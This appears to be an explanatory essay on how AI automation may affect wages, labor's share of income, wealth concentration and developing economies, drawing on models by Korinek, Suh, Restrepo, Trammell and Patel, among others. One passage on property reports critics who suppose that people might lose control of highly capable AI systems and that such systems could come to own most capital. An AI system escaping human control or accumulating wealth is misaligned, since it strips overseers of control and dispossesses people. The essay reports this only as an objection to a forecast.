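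Cash machines took over much of the work of American bank tellers, and James Bessen (2015) found that the average city branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to about 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40 percent more of them in cities, and the total number of tellers did not fall. Tellers also took on new tasks, such as selling loans. From about 2010, however, customers moved to banking by phone, banks closed branches, and teller jobs disappeared quickly.

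New tasks have mattered a great deal across the economy. David Autor and three other economists (2024) found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated that automation lowered the demand for labor by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, automation lowered it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labor share, which unions also affect.

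AI might do the new tasks too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a new job usually recombines old abilities. Someone who writes prompts for AI has to decide what result to ask for, write the request, read the answer and judge whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. A machine with all these abilities could do the new job as soon as the job existed. So new tasks protect workers only if they include something that machines can't do.

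### When more automation starts to lower pay

Korinek and Suh also worked out how far automation can go before pay falls. In the formulas below, *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the number of machines per worker.

output per worker = 1 ÷ (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

pay = (output per worker × (1 − a))²

This is a simple case of the model, in which a machine does as much as a person and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The unit is what one worker could make without machines. If automation goes so far that each automated task has fewer machines than each remaining task has people, employers move some people back to the automated tasks. Pay then equals what a machine earns, which is 1.

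| Share of tasks machines can do | Pay, 4 machines per worker | Labor share, 4 machines | Pay, 40 machines per worker | Labor share, 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.3 | 90% | 2.7 | 99% |
| 60% | 2.6 | 64% | 5.6 | 95% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 20% | 12.8 | 71% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 2% |

With 4 machines per worker, pay peaks when machines can do about 55 percent of tasks. After that, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks faster than the extra output raises demand for those tasks. With 40 machines per worker, pay keeps rising until machines can do about 84 percent of tasks. In both cases, pay eventually falls back to its starting level, because once machines can do every task, a worker's labor is worth only as much as a machine's.

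In the table, the labor share falls even while pay rises. When automation goes from 40 to 60 percent of tasks with 4 machines per worker, the labor share drops from 90 to 64 percent, but pay rises by 14 percent.

Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation makes machines more profitable, so their owners save more and build more of them, which moves the economy from the column with 4 machines toward the one with 40. If machines suddenly became able to do 80 percent of tasks, pay in the example would fall from 2.6 to 1.0, then rise to 12.8 once owners had built ten times as many machines.

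### Why the last human tasks pay so well

Pay rises that far because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A hospital with unlimited free scans and the same number of surgeons can't perform many more operations. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

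Suppose AI could do some tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, and that those tasks now earn a share *s* of all income. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), so most of the gain comes as *s* gets close to 1. Software is about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Output would rise by 25 percent if the unlimited tasks now earned a fifth of income, double if they earned half, and increase tenfold if they earned nine-tenths.

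Programming already seems to have weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With an elasticity of 0.5, those figures fit if writing code was about 36 percent of the work behind a release. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to use it. Downloads didn't rise in line with the extra code either. The fit is only suggestive, because 180 percent is the top of a range and some of the extra code may have been worth little.

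Jones and Tonetti also estimate from American data that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. They estimate that if businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, by 2023 the country would have lost 87 percent of the growth in output that extra capital and labor don't explain. They relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

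Their forecasts vary widely with the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The numbers have also changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures that put output 4 percent higher by 2040 and suggest an explosion might become visible only after 2100. By July, the fastest scenario had growth of 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor replied in a blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), that growth would be at least 30 percent because automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

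Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees with Jones that even very capable AI will add modestly to growth in the medium term. I would put less weight on the dates than on the mechanism. The weak-link argument explains well why fast progress in one activity can leave total output almost unchanged, but it gives little guidance on how many years people will still be needed for the remaining tasks.

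Only people who can do the weak-link tasks would also get the high pay for them. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which some workers' skills are easier to automate than others'. In that case, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more, while automation lowers the value of most people's labor. Average pay could rise for years while median pay fell.

### When no necessary task is left

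Transformative AI can mean any AI that greatly changes the economy, but this section uses the term in its strongest sense, AI able to do essentially all economically valuable work without human help. Korinek and Suh, like many AI companies, call this artificial general intelligence. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) compares its arrival to the Industrial Revolution. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and a growing population kept pay near subsistence. Afterward, labor was scarce, and pay rose along with a roughly twentyfold increase in output. If people can build machines that replace workers, labor is no longer scarce.

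Korinek and Suh simulated four paths, starting from an economy in which workers receive 66 percent of income.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rises roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Burst of automation | Most tasks quickly, but some remain for people | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |
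| Transformative AI in 20 years | Every task | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Transformative AI in 5 years | Every task | Collapses after about 3 years |

Pay in these simulations falls from 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds, while output grows by 18 percent a year in the long run. That growth rate comes almost directly from the assumptions. Korinek and Suh suppose that a unit of capital working without people makes half a unit of output a year. Subtracting 10 percent for wear and 4 percent for households' impatience leaves 36 percent, which they halve because households don't like to put off spending. The simulations are good evidence that pay can collapse while output soars, but not of how fast either would happen.

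Pay can do worse if minerals or land are scarce. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model and it earns 10 percent of income, pay peaks after about ten years even under business as usual, and by year 25 labor is no longer scarce. Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey similar models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, including one by Robin Hanson in which robots and people compete to do the same work on a fixed amount of land. As robots become cheaper and more numerous, landowners receive a steady share of rising output and human pay eventually falls to zero. If technology improves other equipment but not the robots, pay merely stops rising.

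AI that did research, however, would make both people and machines more productive, and Korinek and Suh find that this raises pay along with the returns to capital. They also find that slowing automation could leave workers much better off, though the economy would give up a growing part of its potential output.

### Pay tied to the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less bleak result. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. In the model, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People may still work beside them or do supplementary work that isn't worth automating, but the cost of having computers do the same work limits their pay, as in Jackson and Kanik's model.

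Suppose doing one worker's job takes 5 units of computing power, and each unit can make $10,000 worth of goods a year. The worker then earns about $50,000. A hundred such workers earn $5 million, and if the economy also has 500 units of computing power, the owners of those units earn $5 million too. If the economy grows to 50,000 units, the owners earn $500 million. The workers still earn $50,000 each, but their share of total income has fallen from 50 percent to about 1 percent.

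That pay would depend on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10<sup>21</sup>, which would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replacing a worker took a whole brain's worth of computing, people would remain well paid until companies had built vastly more of it. But programs already do some jobs with far less computing than a brain uses, so the need for computing may do little to protect pay.

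Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good jobs if machines are better at everything, though people sometimes argue that it does. It still gives people something to do, but the pay may not cover their living costs. In Restrepo's model, the economy keeps needing more of every kind of bottleneck work, which a fixed number of people can't supply alone, so computers do some of each kind and their cost sets the price of the work. Horses had a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

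Restrepo proves that total pay can't fall below its level before AI. If a few workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing things as they had before, firms in a competitive economy would already have hired them to do that work. The proof fails if the zone needs scarce land or energy, because the workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

In Restrepo's result, "before" means an economy with no computing power at all. In the earlier table, pay is 1.0 with no machines and 1.0 again when machines can do everything. The proof allows pay to rise to 12.8 in between and then lose nearly all of that gain. Today's workers already benefit from machines that are scarce and complement their labor, so the result doesn't guarantee anyone's present wage. In Restrepo's account of the transition, a group of workers earns extra while only its members can do some bottleneck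 work, and loses that extra pay when computers can do the last of its tasks.

Restrepo expects a smoother transition if automation is limited by computing power than if it is limited by know-how. When firms know how to automate a job but lack the computers, they do it gradually and workers have time to change jobs. When computers are plentiful and a new method suddenly works, firms adopt it at once. Some workers' pay then drops abruptly, while workers whose jobs the method can't do earn large temporary premiums.

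### Work that customers want a person to do

Customers might keep paying for human work even if a machine could do it. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI raises output to 1,000, and people choose to spend a tenth of it on things they want only from humans, such as live music, religious services and care from a person they know. Workers now receive 100. Their share has fallen from 60 to 10 percent, but they earn two-thirds more than before.

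Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people would prefer humans to do even if machines could do it, and give priests and judges as examples. They find that pay could keep growing after machines can technically do everything, if there are enough of these jobs. Restrepo doubts that the preference would be that strong. Many people might prefer a human therapist today, but they might feel differently about a machine that was available at any hour, never got tired and did the job better than the best therapists.

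The disagreement is about how much extra customers would still pay to have a person do the work once machines were both better and cheaper. Present spending habits are weak evidence, because nobody has yet had that choice across most of the economy. The amount could also vary by activity. People still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades, but few insist on having a human calculate their taxes.

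### What more capital does to capital's share

As capital accumulates, its owners' share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ), which measures how easily one can replace the other.

new ratio of capital's to labor's income = old ratio × (growth in capital per worker)<sup>(σ − 1) ÷ σ</sup>

If capital receives 35 percent of income, the ratio is 35 ÷ 65, or 0.54. Suppose capital per worker grows tenfold. If σ is 0.6, the exponent is −0.67 and the ratio falls to 0.12, which gives capital about 10 percent of income. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is 0.33 and the ratio rises to 1.16, which gives capital about 54 percent.

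| After a tenfold rise in capital per worker | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1.5 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income (35% at the start) | 10% | 54% | 84% |
| Output per worker, as a multiple of the start | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Pay, as a multiple of the start | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Income per unit of capital, as a multiple of the start | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1.0 |

Pay doubles in the middle column even though labor's share falls from 65 to 46 percent. Trammell and Korinek show more generally that if capital and labor are the only inputs, more capital raises pay unless the two are perfect substitutes, in which case pay stays the same. A falling labor share is therefore a poor warning sign for pay, though it does mean that owning capital matters more.

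The formula treats the set of automated tasks as fixed. When firms automate more tasks, capital's share can rise even if σ is below 1, so the American labor share could fall without capital and labor becoming easy substitutes. If firms automate every task, capital and labor become perfect substitutes, even if the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another.

### Piketty's spiral

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate until wars or heavy taxes interrupt the process, because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

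Piketty's spiral needs σ to be above 1. Otherwise the rich undermine their own incomes by saving. One person can use only so many hammers, so as hammers pile up, their owners earn less from each one and the people who can swing them earn more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital doesn't easily replace labor in the United States. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labor, as one would expect if businesses were short of labor.

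Machines that needed no workers would remove this correction. Suppose one family has $100 million, earns 10 percent a year on it and reinvests four-fifths of the income. Another has $100,000, earns 8 percent and reinvests half. The first fortune grows by 8 percent a year and the second by 4 percent, so over 50 years the first goes from 1,000 times the size of the second to about 6,600 times. Today the second family would also earn wages, which other people's saving would tend to raise. In a fully automated economy, its only income would be the return on its $100,000.

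Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth. But poorer people's wealth is mostly in ordinary houses, which robots and data centers don't need. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1 percent, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 for share ownership. The highest Gini coefficient for income on record in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

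Private firms could widen the gap further. Their share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and many AI companies have grown very large before selling shares to the public. Trammell and Patel expect the shift toward private firms to continue, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. They concede that AI might instead make such companies easier to value, or make it easier to pool small savings.

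Inheritance would also matter more. People now save from their wages and spend the savings in old age, and each generation of workers gets a new start. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much the parents passed on. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Rich families could also use trusts to keep their heirs from overspending, which would remove one of the main ways that fortunes have broken up.

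### How much would be left for labor

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but argues that the share need not approach 100 percent. That would happen only if machines could replace people perfectly at everything or if capital kept growing without limit. Investors add capital only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Advanced chips might lose 30 percent of their value a year, mostly because better ones replace them. If savers also want a 3 percent return, every additional machine must earn more than 33 percent a year for capital to keep growing without limit. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

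The formula above supports part of this. When σ is 1.5, income per unit of capital keeps falling as capital accumulates, toward about an eighth of its starting level. If buildings and machines initially earned 12 percent a year, their return would fall toward about 1.5 percent, too little to cover the cost of replacing them. So an elasticity above 1 isn't enough to produce Piketty's spiral unless machines also become much more productive.

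But in Korinek and Suh's simulations, a unit of capital earns 50 percent a year, well above Albrecht's 33 percent. Raising capital's annual loss of value from 10 to 30 percent slows long-run growth from 18 to 8 percent but doesn't stop it. Albrecht's figure is also too pessimistic for the economy as a whole. A chip loses value partly because the same money buys a better one the next year, so an investor who replaces old chips gets more computing for each dollar. Albrecht counts that loss in full but discusses the progress behind it only in general terms.

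Trammell and Patel narrowed the dispute in notes they added to their essay in January 2026. They use "full automation" to mean that producing the things people value doesn't require labor, and they say people might still work and even earn very high wages. They also argue that a few jobs that customers reserve for people wouldn't preserve labor's share of income if customers accept machine-made alternatives as close substitutes. Albrecht's scenario, in which capital receives 70 or 80 percent of income and workers still earn a useful amount, therefore remains possible during a long transition. Ownership would then already be the country's main source of income, though not most people's.

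### Whether today's owners would keep what they own

Another critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their premises, but that several of those premises should not be taken for granted. People would have to stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Human owners would have to keep nearly all the capital, even though AI systems would be the best investors and might be allowed to own property. Governments would also have to keep enforcing claims to wealth on a scale that no legal system has ever protected.

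Zvi quotes a similar objection from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson found it odd to imagine AI that powerful still being under human control and obeying the property laws of 2025. He thought it more realistic that people would lose control of it, or that abundance would change how societies understood property.

These objections weaken the essay as a forecast for the next century, but they give no reason to expect that people could still live from work. If AI systems came to own most capital, people without assets would have no more income than under Trammell and Patel's assumptions, and people with assets might lose theirs. The changes in ideas of property that Thompson raises could lead societies to share the machines more widely, or could lead those who controlled the machines to stop recognizing everyone else's claims.

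Zvi also questions whether extreme inequality would be a problem in itself. Someone who had a thousand times their present wealth and didn't age might hardly care that other people owned galaxies. Patel disagrees, and thinks it would be hard to justify basing such vast fortunes on who happened to own capital at the start. Zvi is more concerned that the rich would turn their wealth into political power.

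Even so, Zvi doesn't think that markets and falling prices alone would support people whose work had become worthless. Compensating them would take a small share of the increased output. If workers now receive 60 of every 100 units produced, and output rises to 1,000 while pay falls to zero, transferring 6 percent of output to them would replace their lost pay.

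## Whether AI's gains would reach poorer countries

When the winners and losers from AI live under the same government, it can tax some of the extra output to pay displaced workers. But if AI companies in California gain income and garment workers in Dhaka lose it, the American government has no duty to pay those workers, and the government of Bangladesh can't tax the companies' owners. A poor country's prospects therefore depend on what it can still sell, what it can buy more cheaply, and whether its own people can use the technology.

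### The export route out of poverty

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) recount in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that advisers once told South Korea its comparative advantage lay in growing rice. The government noticed that nobody had become rich by growing rice, and promoted manufacturing instead. Like Taiwan before it and China later, South Korea began with simple goods that took a lot of cheap labor. Factory exports created jobs for people leaving farms, earned the foreign currency to buy machines, and helped firms learn to make more complex goods.

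This route depends on foreign buyers benefiting from cheap labor. Suppose a jacket takes an hour to sew, and that hour costs $20 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one. Shipping and delay add $3, so the poor country's factory wins the order at $5. If a machine can then sew the jacket in the rich country for $4, the poor country's factory has to pay less than $1 an hour to keep the order. It could buy the same machine, but its jackets would then cost $7 with shipping and delay, and its cheap labor would no longer be an advantage.

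So far, industrial robots in rich countries have not always taken work from poorer ones. Adidas opened two highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then closed them by 2020 and moved some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia. Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that rich countries that used more robots bought more from poorer countries, because their factories grew and needed more parts. But Marius Faber (2020) found that American robots reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that competed with them.

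Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a country can no longer grow by exporting labor-intensive manufactures alone, but the evidence on robots is too mixed to show that this strategy has stopped working. They also suggested that poor countries could export more services, such as call-center work and labeling images for AI systems, but warned that work companies can send abroad may also be easier to automate. They wrote this in 2021, before chatbots could hold a conversation with a customer.

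### How a richer world can make a poor country poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model in which poor countries supply labor to the world economy and own little else:

world output = machines<sup>*a*</sup> × workers<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

Here *a* is also the share of income that goes to machine owners, and new labor-saving technology raises it. Suppose the world has 100 workers, 30 of them in a poor country that owns no machines, and *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

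| | Poor country's income | Rich country's income | World income | Poor country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 machines, before | 28 | 127 | 155 | 18% |
| 300 machines, after | 26 | 147 | 173 | 15% |
| 1,000 machines, before | 45 | 206 | 251 | 18% |
| 1,000 machines, after | 47 | 269 | 316 | 15% |

As within a single country, automation takes tasks away from workers but also raises output, which increases demand for the work they still do. With 300 machines, the loss of tasks outweighs the extra output and the poor country ends up with less than it had, but with 1,000 machines it gains.

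The poor country's share of world income falls from 18 to 15 percent in both cases, but its people become poorer in only one. Forecasts that AI will widen the gap between countries therefore don't by themselves imply that poor countries will become poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that an absolute loss is also possible. In a country that sells simple factory goods to pay for imported food, workers' pay could fall below what they need to live on.

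The result depends on who owns the machines. With 300 machines in the world, the poor country would have broken even by owning 24, about a quarter of the world average per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners because its economy has already moved well beyond cheap labor.

The loss could also be temporary, because people would build more machines and move the world from 300 toward 1,000. But Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers can lose permanently if land or minerals are scarce enough. The same scarcity held down pay in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

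Countries that depend on natural resource exports face a similar risk. If AI helps factories and power grids use less oil, the world becomes richer and cleaner, but an oil exporter may become poorer, like the country in Samuelson's example that is harmed by a trading partner's progress.

Korinek and Stiglitz add that if a few large companies dominate AI, most of the profits and the tax on them may go to the few "superstar" countries where those companies are based. Those governments would then have little reason to stop the companies from overcharging foreigners. AI companies also keep much of their knowledge secret, whereas governments paid for much earlier research, so poor countries could use it freely.

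In the table, the rich country could restore the poor country's income by giving up 2 of the 20 units it gained. The change therefore passes the potential compensation test, but no world government exists to collect the 2 units. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that national governments would give up the units voluntarily, because governments answer to their own citizens.

### When a country pays foreign AI to do local work

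A country can lose income when AI replaces its workers, even if their work was never exported. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country whose local firms replace staff with AI agents from abroad. Suppose an accounting firm pays its staff $100 for a month's bookkeeping, and a foreign agent can do it for $20. The firm saves $80, and $20 leaves the country. If the bookkeepers quickly find other work worth $100, the country is $80 better off. If wages are already as low as people will accept and nobody hires the bookkeepers, the country loses the $100 they earned and gains only what the firm can add with its savings.

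Levy Yeyati used Brazil's national accounts to work out when this loss outweighs the gain. In local services, when people are out of work, production falls unless the agent costs less than about 15 percent of what the workers it replaces cost. For exporters the limit is about 66 percent, because an exporter with lower costs can sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency to pay for the agent.

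The 15 percent limit is harder to meet where wages are low. An agent that does an hour's work for $1 costs about 3 percent of a $30 American wage, but a third of a $3 wage. A firm may still find the agent worth buying even though the country as a whole loses.

Residents may be able to consume more even while their country earns less, because local services get cheaper. Levy Yeyati also had no data on how many tasks firms have handed to agents or what they pay, so tried many values for each. The model describes a danger but does not show that any country faces it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) studies a related risk in Latin America, where people who lose formal jobs often turn to informal work such as street selling. In its model, each extra informal worker adds less output than the one before.

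### What cheaper imports are worth

A country can also gain from AI that it doesn't use. If German engineers and Indian programmers become more productive, the things they make get cheaper for a buyer in Colombia. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimated how large this effect could be over ten years, using a model that links 76 economies and 45 industries. They started from the gains in each industry:

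productivity gain = gain on a task × share of tasks AI can help with × rise in the share of firms using AI

The model uses a 30 percent productivity gain on each task AI helps with, based on experiments like the one with customer-support agents. If AI can help with half of an industry's tasks and another 40 percent of its firms adopt it, the industry's productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent. The model then calculates how prices and trade change.

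In the central case, AI raises the yearly growth of income per head by between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. After ten years, the country that gains least would be about 1 percent richer than without AI, and the country that gains most would be nearly 10 percent richer. The table shows estimates for some countries, from the slowest spread of AI considered to the fastest.

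| Countries | Added yearly growth in income per head, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03 to 0.2 |
| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| India, China | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| United States, Switzerland, Luxembourg | 0.4 to 1.2 |

Every country in the table gains, but the gap between rich and poor countries mostly widens. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD. Filippucci and colleagues found that a country's gain depends much more on its own use of AI than on its mix of industries. If all the countries used AI as much as the United States does, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, instead of 0.1.

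One study tested whether a country could simply wait for cheap imports by assuming that each country in turn never used AI while all the others did. The typical OECD country then gained only 0.03 percentage points a year, which would make it about 0.3 percent richer after a decade. Its imports got cheaper, but its exports faced more productive rivals, which nearly canceled the benefit.

The estimates are weaker evidence about the danger Korinek and Stiglitz describe than they might seem, because the model assumes that everyone who wants work keeps it. It also leaves out the profits of AI companies and the possibility that rich countries will bring factory and call-center work home. The published results cover only OECD and G20 countries, which excludes Bangladesh, Kenya and Ethiopia. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper on poorer countries, predicts that these countries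 will gain less because they have few of the industries where AI helps most, such as finance and software.

Economists at the World Trade Organization are more hopeful. In the most optimistic scenario in *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers and Kalachyhin, 2025), AI raises world output by an extra 13 percent over 15 years, and poorer economies get more of this if they improve their digital infrastructure.

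### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). The share was 28.8 percent in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, a wider gap than in the previous quarter. It was about 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 64 percent in Singapore and 33 percent in the United States.

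Use of Anthropic's Claude differs widely between countries. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that income and the share of people in white-collar jobs account for most of the differences in AI use between countries. The proportion of a country's tasks that AI could do explained almost nothing beyond those two factors.

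Fan and Nguyen (2026), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimated the value of the time people save by using AI. They used samples of a million Claude conversations, sorted by country and type of work, and multiplied the hours saved by local wages. The total was $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of the combined output of 86 countries.

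High-income countries received 96 percent of the value of the time AI saved. The savings were worth 4.2 percent of output there, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. This gap is far larger than the gap in the number of users. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month may count as a user but saves little time, and few people in poor countries have the office jobs in which AI saves the most time.

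Within countries, too, the savings go mostly to well-paid occupations. Fan and Nguyen measured this with an index that is 0 when the savings are spread in proportion to jobs and close to 1 when only the best-paid occupations get them. The index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where fewer than 5 percent of workers are professionals.

They found that the index fell faster in countries where English is an official language. They suggest this is because those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents are in English and so are well represented in the text AI learns from. A Kenyan teacher might then get better answers about the national curriculum than a teacher in Senegal, even if both can chat in their own language. The effect is small, though. The index fell by an extra 0.004 every three months, and at that rate India would need more than 20 years to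 reach the current American figure.

The total is much less certain than the pattern. Claude itself estimated the hours saved. It estimated, for example, that changing existing software takes a person 3.5 hours alone and 18 minutes with AI. Fan and Nguyen also had to guess Claude's share of all AI use, and other reasonable guesses put the total between $1.6 trillion and $6.1 trillion. The data leave out business software that connects to Claude directly, and China, where Anthropic doesn't operate. Fan and Nguyen valued the time saved at current wages, so the total doesn't show whether workers gained anything from saving it.

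Computing power is even more unevenly spread than AI use. The United States and China have 86 percent of the world's data center capacity, according to Microsoft's AI diffusion report of November 2025. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University found in 2025 that fewer than 35 countries had large cloud data centers with specialized AI chips. Someone in Lagos can use a model that runs in Virginia, so a country can benefit without its own data centers. But the payment goes abroad, and a foreign company or government can cut off the service.

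### Call centers

Customer support is one of the main services that poor countries sell to rich ones, and chatbots can do this work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on from call centers found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

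The Philippines' call-center industry, one of the largest, still reports growth. Its trade association says call centers and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, or roughly 3 percent on a base of about 1.8 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

Both reports can be true. If companies let chatbots answer the easy questions and close their expensive call centers at home, they may send the harder calls to Manila, where labor costs less. The AI assistant that helped mostly Filipino agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour also made each agent better value for employers. But with the same number of customers, a company whose agents resolve 15 percent more problems needs 13 percent fewer agents, so the industry can keep growing only as long as it keeps winning work from elsewhere. The association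 also has an interest in sounding confident, and its figures include back-office work as well as calls.

The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, and that the risk is more than three times as high in rich countries, according to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), a copy of the bank's press release. Farmers and market traders face little risk, but the jobs at risk include many of the office and service jobs that offered a way out of farming.

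### Trials of tutors, doctors' assistants and advisers

AI can also benefit people in poorer countries without producing anything for export. These countries are short of teachers, doctors and farming experts, so a cheap AI substitute for them could be worth more there than in a rich country.

The largest measured effects are in schools. In a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot after school for six weeks with guidance from teachers. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that students offered the program scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested a WhatsApp math tutor with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Those who used it for an hour a week over eight months improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the others. By comparison, David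 Evans and Fei Yuan found a median effect of 0.1 standard deviations across 234 studies of education programs in low- and middle-income countries.

In both trials, only the students with AI got extra lesson time. Some of the gain may come from the additional hours, which a human tutor or a good workbook might have used just as well. In a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but that the students who used it did 17 percent worse than the others on an exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

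In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested a program that reads a clinician's notes and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. Independent doctors who reviewed some of the records found 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the program. Patients' health didn't clearly improve. Later, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

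Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either an AI mentor or a standard business guide, and found that the mentor had no average effect on sales and profits. It raised them by about 15 percent for entrepreneurs who had been doing well, but lowered them by about 8 percent for those who had been struggling, apparently because the struggling entrepreneurs asked about harder problems. As in some of the studies of office workers, users had to judge which advice to follow.

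The evidence on farming comes mostly from tools simpler than AI. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach (2019) combined several trials and found that advice by mobile phone raised yields by about 4 percent. AI could tailor such advice to a farmer's soil, crop and language, and might raise yields more. AI also improves weather forecasts, and in 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. There is still little good evidence of how much these newer tools add to harvests.

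### Open models, electricity and a signal

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends that governments in developing countries adapt AI to local languages and institutions, which it says takes more than importing AI tools but doesn't require building huge models of their own. Open-weight models make adaptation easier. For example, a university in Nairobi can download one and train it further on Swahili medical notes without asking permission.

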